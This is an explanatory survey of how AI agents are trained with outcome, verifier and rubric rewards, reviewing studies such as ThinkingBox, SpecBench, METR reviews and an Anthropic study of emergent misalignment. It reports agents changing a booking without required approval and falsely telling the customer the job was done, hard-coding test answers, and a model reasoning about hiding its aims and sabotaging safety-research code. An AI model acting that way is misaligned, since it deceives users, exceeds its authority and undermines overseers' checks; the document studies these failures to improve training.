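Over a whole attempt, the credits add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, apart from luck that averages out, so the policy with the highest total credit also has the highest pass rate. Some methods use Q alone as the reward, which doesn't guarantee this, because an agent could collect high values by spending many turns in promising states and then fail.

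### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known practical evidence for outcome rewards. Its experimental version, R1-Zero, made large gains on the AIME competition without step-level scores, although its solutions could run to thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and people cannot label enough of them. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computing power in large-scale training.

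The conditions suited a pass-or-fail reward. The untrained model's accuracy on the competition was 15.6%. If it had solved each training problem at that rate, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both successes and failures. Each attempt was also a single response, with no environment to reset and no unpredictable replies.

Outcome rewards have since worked for agents as well. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, GRPO alone raised success on software repair by about five points for both models, even though one model averaged about 84 turns per attempt. On the travel-planning tasks of Wu and colleagues, a pass-or-fail reward did nearly as well as the best alternative. The agents in both studies already had some ability before this training.

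### Checking the database after the work

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a more recent test of outcome rewards on office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sandbox in which agents handle requests at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. The agent reads company policy, looks up and changes records, and questions a customer or employee played by another language model. This simulated user reveals some facts only when asked.

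When the attempt ends, a program compares the database with the state that it should now be in. A wrong value, a missing change or an extra change means failure. In 30 of the 507 test tasks, a judge model also checks a specific requirement for the final message, such as not revealing confidential information. The reward is the product of all the checks,

**V = c₁ · c₂ · … · c_m**

with each c equal to 0 or 1, and the agent receives nothing before the end. The program does not care how the agent got there, so it can look up records in a different order or recover from a failed command without losing reward.

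In one task in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveller everything was done. After training, the model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

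Li and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 187 tasks that were not in the test. Each of the 50 training steps used 18 groups of eight attempts, or 7,200 attempts in total, about 38 per task. R1-Zero's training used more than 700 times as many. The training program replaced groups in which all attempts had the same result, so it probably ran more than 7,200. Training used 24 graphics processors.

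The average success rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above the 58.3% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The number of tasks that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. That number is very sensitive to small improvements, because an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, while one that passes 99% of the time has an 82% chance. GPT-6 Astra was still much more consistent, passing 231 tasks in all 20 attempts.

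Training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. It did not widen the range of tasks the model could solve. The number of tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary for Korean developers.

Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, using a method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table shows average success rates in per cent:

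| Type of work | Qwen3.8-27B before | After | Qwen3.5-9B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 64.0 | 67.9 | 19.9 | 41.9 |
| Car insurance | 47.9 | 56.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Hotel bookings | 53.4 | 62.7 | 4.7 | 15.4 |
| Bank IT support | 47.9 | 62.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Consulting IT and staff support | 45.7 | 54.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| All | 51.7 | 60.8 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

These tasks are moderately long. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 13 to 16 turns per attempt, depending on the type of work, and about 12 tool calls. This is similar in length to tasks on realistic websites but much shorter than many software repairs.

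The experiment did not include a version with step rewards, so it shows that a pass-or-fail reward can work here but not whether another approach would work better. The test also covers the same kinds of work as the training. PyTorchKR notes that the project's documentation describes the result as transfer to new tasks within the same areas, although a blog post about it had claimed broader generalization. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks. However, different models played the user in training and testing, so the agent cannot simply have learned the habits of one simulated user.

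### Conditions that make the final result sufficient

The successful cases share several conditions, and the most important is that the agent already succeeds sometimes. Li and colleagues ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task to estimate its chance of success. For the main experiment, they kept tasks where that chance was between 8% and 90%. With an 8% chance of success, 49% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. With a 90% chance, 57% do, and in the middle of the range nearly all do. This selection gave GRPO something to learn from at the start, which a random set of difficult tasks might not have done.

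The smaller model's results fit this explanation. It improved by 22 points on the online shop, where it had already solved a fifth of the tasks, but by only about one point on the two kinds of internal support, where it had almost always failed. The shop tasks may also have been easier to improve on for other reasons.

AfterQuery, a company that trained an agent on command-line tasks, judged a pass-or-fail reward too sparse for its weak starting model. It instead based the reward on the share of tests passed. This is still an outcome reward because it depends only on the finished work.

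GRPO also needs every attempt in a group to start from the same point. ThinkingBox gives each attempt its own copy of the records and restores the original state exactly for the next attempt. If attempts shared a database, one agent's refund could change another's task, and their rewards would no longer be comparable. The copies are easy to make because the fictional companies have only 72 to 231 database rows each. Copying a real company's systems would be much harder, and some work cannot be repeated at all.

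Cheap copies also let a developer run many attempts in parallel. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise from giving every turn the same credit, so more computing power can often compensate for crude credit. Time is a separate limit. If each attempt took eight hours, 7,200 attempts in a row would take more than six years. Running 144 at a time would shorten this to about 17 days, but running more in parallel would not shorten it further unless the number of training steps changed. The largest developers have the computing capacity to run many attempts at once. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on clusters of 10,000 processors for a model with a text window of a million tokens. Smaller teams may find it cheaper to get more information from each attempt.

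The last condition is that the check measures whether the task was actually done. Microsoft describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, although that field in the booking was still empty. Li and colleagues found that such failures are common. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records. A reward based on the agent's final message or its tool calls could have counted most of these attempts as successes.

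A check also has to distinguish an agent's mistakes from technical faults. If a server error caused one of eight correct attempts to be scored as a failure, GRPO would give that attempt an advantage of −2.65. The version of ThinkingBox in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* therefore reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks.

Even a careful check covers only what its designers chose to include. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the final message does not affect the result, so an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly to the customer still passes.

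## When work passes the check but is not good

A verifier can reject good work (a false negative), such as a correct repair of the calendar library that fails because a test uses a different function name. It can also accept bad work (a false positive), such as a repair that handles only the dates in the tests. Both errors distort a measured pass rate, but false positives can do more damage in training.

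### How training multiplies a shortcut

Suppose a task is so hard that honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejects half of these successes, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one pass falls from 15% to 8%. The agent learns more slowly, but still from honest work.

Suppose the verifier accepts every honest success, but also accepts 90% of attempts that use a shortcut without solving the problem. If the agent uses the shortcut in 100 of 1,000 attempts, 90 of those pass. If 18 of the 900 honest attempts also pass, shortcuts make up 83% of the attempts that training reinforces.

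GRPO changes the policy gradually, but a cruder method shows where this leads. In each round, it trains the agent to choose each approach as often as that approach appeared among the last round's passing attempts:

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the shortcut | 10% | 83% | 99.6% |
| Attempts that pass | 11% | 75% | 90% |
| Attempts that honestly succeed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

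A developer who saw only the pass rate would think that training had gone very well. Even if the agent used the shortcut in only one attempt out of 1,000 at first, it would use it in two-thirds of attempts after two rounds.

Random errors are less dangerous. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. The result depends on one number:

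**J = share of correct solutions that pass − share of incorrect solutions that pass**

If J is positive, incorrect solutions eventually die out, and the errors mainly slow learning down. If J is negative, incorrect solutions take over. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports compatible results for several kinds of error and model families.

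A positive J does not prevent the takeover in the example, though. J starts at about 0.91 there, because every correct repair passes and only 9% of incorrect attempts do. The formula treats a correct solution as something the agent can choose to produce more often. But on a hard task, the agent can choose only its approach, and the honest approach usually fails.

### Why longer tasks leave more unchecked

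A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with 50 features has 1,225. Developers rarely test every pair, so a larger program usually has more behaviour that no test covers.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which covers a single feature. Hidden tests combine these features without adding new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group records, while a hidden test does both in one query. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

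The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was still 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies, and giving agents more steps did not reliably shrink it. Across all agents, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

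Code size predicts the gap only loosely, and part of the trend comes from how the researchers built the tasks. Long tasks averaged 45,600 lines of code and short ones 5,100, but they had almost the same number of visible tests (54 and 53 on average). Each visible test had to cover about 840 lines in a long task, compared with about 96 in a short one. The gap might grow less for a developer who wrote tests in proportion to the code.

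The gap also doesn't measure how often agents cheat, because an agent that honestly tried to connect the features and failed would show one too. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if the cause were a lack of skill. But some agents did cheat. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognized the test inputs and looked up stored answers.

### What reviewers thought of passing code

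Comparisons with human review show how much a test suite misses, even on ordinary repairs. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Without seeing the maintainers' tests, the agent passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

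METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly implement the core function. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, so the agent had still done much of the work. But four changes are too few to estimate how often passing changes are ready to merge. Even if half of them were, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

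In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

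Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored project standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor quality, so its approval rate was barely higher.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which a human contributor can normally do. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, so current models may do better. Approval rates rose more slowly over time than test pass rates, but this trend was not statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

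### Tests that reject correct repairs

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The company's o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

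In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task's tests call a new function by a name that does not appear in the description, so a valid repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention. The audit concentrated on tasks that o3 often failed, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the set. The flawed tasks it found still make up about 16% of all 500 tasks.

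METR found fewer false negatives than OpenAI. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found valid work on only one of those tasks. The two results do not conflict, because METR examined whether particular rejected changes were good, while OpenAI examined whether the tests could reject a correct change.

Tests that are too strict can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. An agent trained on such tests would get more reward for remembering or guessing hidden details than for a sound fix.

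OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the set. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the set from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

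### Grading for a maintainer's approval

Some developers have tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that the coding company Cognition developed with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. For each task, a maintainer lists the faults that would stop a merge, along with less serious points of quality. A change with any serious fault scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

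One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of that warning would move. The maintainer's criteria count this as a serious fault.

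FrontierCode combines ordinary tests of behaviour, a program that checks whether the agent edited files it should have left alone, and a language model that reviews style and design. Another program runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. The tests must also pass on the repaired code, because a test that always failed would meet the first requirement.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more merge-blocking criteria. It places more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in related code that the request does not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in the company's comparison.

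A change with a serious fault earns nothing and any other change earns at most full marks, so these scores are not merge rates. Fable 5.2 must have met all the merge-blocking criteria in at least 49.1% of attempts, and probably more. The new version also separates models more clearly. Opus 5.5 fell 9 points from its 54.6% on the previous version, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The larger tasks and the stricter criteria may both have contributed.

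Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false-positive rate for their benchmark than for SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Cognition also sells its own coding agent.

### When gaming spreads beyond the task

The false positives discussed so far do harm by letting bad code through. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (November 2025), suggests that training with a gameable reward can also change how a model behaves outside the training tasks. The researchers started from a model with only basic pretraining and taught it about ways to exploit test programs, through either additional training documents or instructions in its input. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's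 own training that they knew could be exploited.

The model learned to exploit the tests, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to score worse on evaluations of different kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained into it. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about appearing well-behaved while hiding other aims. When working on software for AI safety research, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage the code in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

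The researchers tested several remedies. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the model from exploiting the tests. They also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It then exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think this is because the model no longer associated exploiting tests with being a badly behaved system. This remedy does not improve the quality of the code.

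The study shows that the spread can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where those exploits worked. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four smaller open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on programming problems and supplies this knowledge in the same two ways. It rewards the models based on a lenient check and uses a strict check only to measure how often they cheat.

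### What better checks catch and miss

In the example at the start of this section, the shortcut passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 2%. A second check would have to catch about 98% of shortcuts before honest work received more reward on average than the shortcut. If honest work passed half the time, catching 45% would be enough. Practice on easier tasks helps by raising the pass rate of honest work, which makes gaming relatively less rewarding and gives the agent more successes to learn from.

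Hidden tests catch programs that recognize the visible test inputs or handle features only in isolation. They cannot catch faults they do not test for, such as missing documentation, or stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. In its 2025 study, METR had to exclude several runs in which the agent found the maintainers' own solution online. If the hidden tests supply the training reward, the agent can learn from its scores what they fail to check, so developers need to reserve some tests for auditing.

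Hidden tests are more useful for some kinds of failure than others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. A language model judge detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. But in SpecBench, hidden tests exposed large gaps. The *EvilGenie* problems are much smaller, and a reader can often recognize a deliberate cheat in a short program. It is much harder to see from the code alone that two parts of a large system do not work together.

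Stricter tests catch more incomplete repairs, but they may also reject more valid ones. To reduce both errors, FrontierCode's task writers try to pass each check with a deliberately bad solution, then write a good solution that differs from the reference and make sure it passes. If a good solution fails only because of something superficial, such as a function name, a language model can adapt the tests to fit. Each task took more than 40 hours, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. At that rate, the 3,200 software tasks that Hou and colleagues used for training would take more than 128,000 hours.

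Combining several verifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Two language models reading the same code may miss the same fault, whereas a test suite and a reader are more likely to catch different ones. But if a change has to pass every verifier, more good work is rejected. Three independent checks that each reject 10% of good work will together reject about 27% of it. Adding a judge model to the reward also gives the agent something new to exploit, as happened with step scores.

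Penalties can work even when a detector catches few shortcuts. If the detector catches 10% of shortcuts and the agent loses 10 points each time, the average reward for a shortcut falls from 0.9 to −0.1. But if the detector also wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work falls from 0.02 to −0.08, and the agent would do best by submitting nothing.

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* reports some success with limits on unsupported claims, skipped checks and tampering with tools. The measured rate of gaming fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. Human auditors estimated the rate at 4.6%, against 8.1% for a baseline method given the same information. Under attacks designed to evade the detector, the rate rose to 7.1%. The method also changes how it assigns credit to steps, so these results do not show how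 much the limits contributed.

Detectors are more reliable when their designers know in advance what cheating will look like. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a weakness in each of 89 command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent exploits it. No judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but the program would miss an agent that found another way to pass without doing the work.

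## Scoring work that no program can check

Training an agent to write reports, give advice or design buildings still requires scoring thousands of attempts, far more than experts could mark by hand. Developers therefore train a model to predict which work people prefer, or have a language model mark the work against written criteria.

### Learning a score from people's choices

A preference reward model learns from comparisons. People see two pieces of work on the same request and choose the better one, and the model learns scores that fit their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in this form:

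**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))**

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two pieces. A piece that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores two summaries at 1.2 and 0.2, and a person picks the second. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so training raises the second score and lowers the first.

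Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability the same. A score of 3 therefore means only that people would probably prefer the piece to one that scores 2, not that it is good. GRPO needs only these differences, because it subtracts the group's average from each score.

### How the score and the quality come apart

A reward model can rank ordinary work correctly and still be a bad target for training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a question:

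| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is partly based on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that is strongest in answer 3. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so a test on typical answers would rarely reveal a problem. But suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n:

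| Answers drawn | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, the selection mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, and quality improves. With more draws, it finds the rare answer 3 more often. The reward keeps rising while quality falls below its starting point. Researchers call this over-optimization.

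Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human comparisons were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the formula:

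**gain = d · (a − b · d)**

The distance d measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but had to move the model further to reach the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the reward models were little better than guessing.

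Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer small reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons for the score to rise again by as much as it did between 600 and 300,000. A plain logarithm fits the data almost as well and gives 150 million. By either formula, collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to improve the reward model.

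Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories. Their gold model learned from Reddit votes and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. Smaller judges learned from its choices. Each Qwen3 model then wrote pairs of stories, a judge chose one from each pair, and DPO trained the model to write more stories like the chosen ones.

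In one run, where the writer and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. These are Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point fall means the gold model would choose the earlier version's stories over the later version's about 85% of the time. Most declines were smaller. Across eight matched pairs of runs, ratings fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with judges that reasoned before choosing and 60 points with judges that answered directly.

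The more accurate judges were often worse for training. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but the writers trained with judges that answered directly were rated higher in seven of the eight pairs. This comparison may favour the direct judges because the gold model also answered directly. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the pairs, it preferred those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. No people rated the stories, so the study cannot show when readers would have noticed a decline.

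### Turning criteria into a reward

A preference score does not show which qualities it rewards. A rubric lists them as criteria for a particular task, each with a weight, and a judge model marks which ones the work meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as:

**reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)**

A pass-or-fail check is a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. The table applies these weights to two invented research reports on whether a town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones:

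| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the buses' whole lifetime | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a source for every cost | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates how cold weather affects range | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Examines at least two towns that have switched | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Opens with a one-page summary | 0.3 | No | No |
| Does not present manufacturers' claims as independent findings | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
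| Reward | | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Suppose report A also shows that the depot's power supply can charge only half the buses, while report B recommends buying all of them. Report B still gets the higher reward because no criterion mentions the power supply. GRPO would train the agent to write more reports like B.

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

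| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9 |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 using a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric helped nearly as much as giving it a rubric without a reference answer, so part of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the paper's main HealthBench tests, so some of the improvement there may come from answers that suited this judge. This concern does not apply to the improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

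### Longer research and office tasks

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. The agent can make up to ten tool calls. They first trained it on 16,000 attempts by GPT-5, then with a version of GRPO on about 9,000 questions.

The rubrics change during training. For most questions, a program searches the web, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria based on the results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest reports on a question and adds criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric does not yet cover. For example, if the agent starts copying passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalize that. The program drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps the ones on which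 their scores differ most.

Training with these rubrics raised the agent's average score on four tests from about 54 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research. Revising the criteria added at most two points to the average compared with keeping only the initial ones, although the gap grew as training continued.

A shorter experiment compared different fixed rubrics. One general rubric for all questions barely changed the average score, from 54.7 before training to 54.8. Criteria written without a web search raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on a search raised it to 56.7. Nearly all of the last gain came from a test on scientific literature, where the score rose by 9.4 points. The other three scores changed by less than two points each, though all four rose substantially in the longer main run. The four tests also use rubrics, so they cannot show whether the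 agent neglected qualities that rubrics tend to omit.

*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to professional tasks in ten fields, training with eight attempts per task and responses of up to 65,536 tokens. Some of its criteria subtract from the reward for serious mistakes. The reward cannot fall below zero, so slightly harmful work and very harmful work can both score zero.

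*Agent-R²* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent to produce office files, first on 3,000 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. A language model scores the files against a rubric and reference files, but it doesn't use tools to inspect them because that would be too slow for training. The check used in training is therefore less thorough than one the developers could run on the finished system.

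An agent can also earn a high weighted score while rarely meeting every criterion. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 spreadsheet tasks with an average of 11 criteria each. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. An agent that met each of 11 independent criteria 92% of the time would have an average rubric score of 92% but would meet all 11 in only about 40% of attempts.

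### How accurate the judges are

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, compares a judge model with human experts as graders of long tasks. The tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared unlabelled work by people and by models, spending more than an hour on each comparison. OpenAI built the judge model, which is based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

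The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If one called a comparison a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, so both figures are less impressive than they look.

The grader is also further from perfect than the five-point difference suggests, because disagreements among the experts lower both agreement rates. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently has the same chance of picking the better work in every comparison. Two experts would agree 70.8% of the time if that chance were 82%. A perfect grader would then agree with an expert 82% of the time, and the real grader would be right in about 74% of comparisons. The true figures depend on how much the comparisons vary in difficulty.

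Newer judges do well when they mark individual criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria, which is within the range that earlier studies found between human graders. These scores are not directly comparable with the *GDPval* figures, because whether a report cites its sources is a much narrower question than which of two reports is better.

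Some errors are systematic. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes studies in which people and reward models favoured longer answers, lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views. Model judges may also favour their own style. The *GDPval* grader agreed less with experts when it marked work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers.

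*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

**score = true quality + bias + noise**

The noise mainly slows learning, as a verifier's random errors do. But an agent can exploit the bias, for example by writing longer reports that are no better.

### Training against a judge

To test how much the choice of judge matters in training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The three newer models served as a reference panel. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

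| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong credits among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

As a judge of ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about one criterion in ten. Late in training, most of the new credits it gave were wrong, because the model being trained had learned to produce the kinds of answers that GPT-4o-mini misjudged. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will remain during training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy among the very best answers matters most.

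Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted work that met only part of a criterion, such as a bus report that examined one town instead of two. They also gave credit when the answer only implied a claim or made a related but different point. With the weaker judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the score was still rising at the end with the stronger judge.

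The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. When this probability stopped rising, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too. The two peaks were never more than 100 training steps apart.

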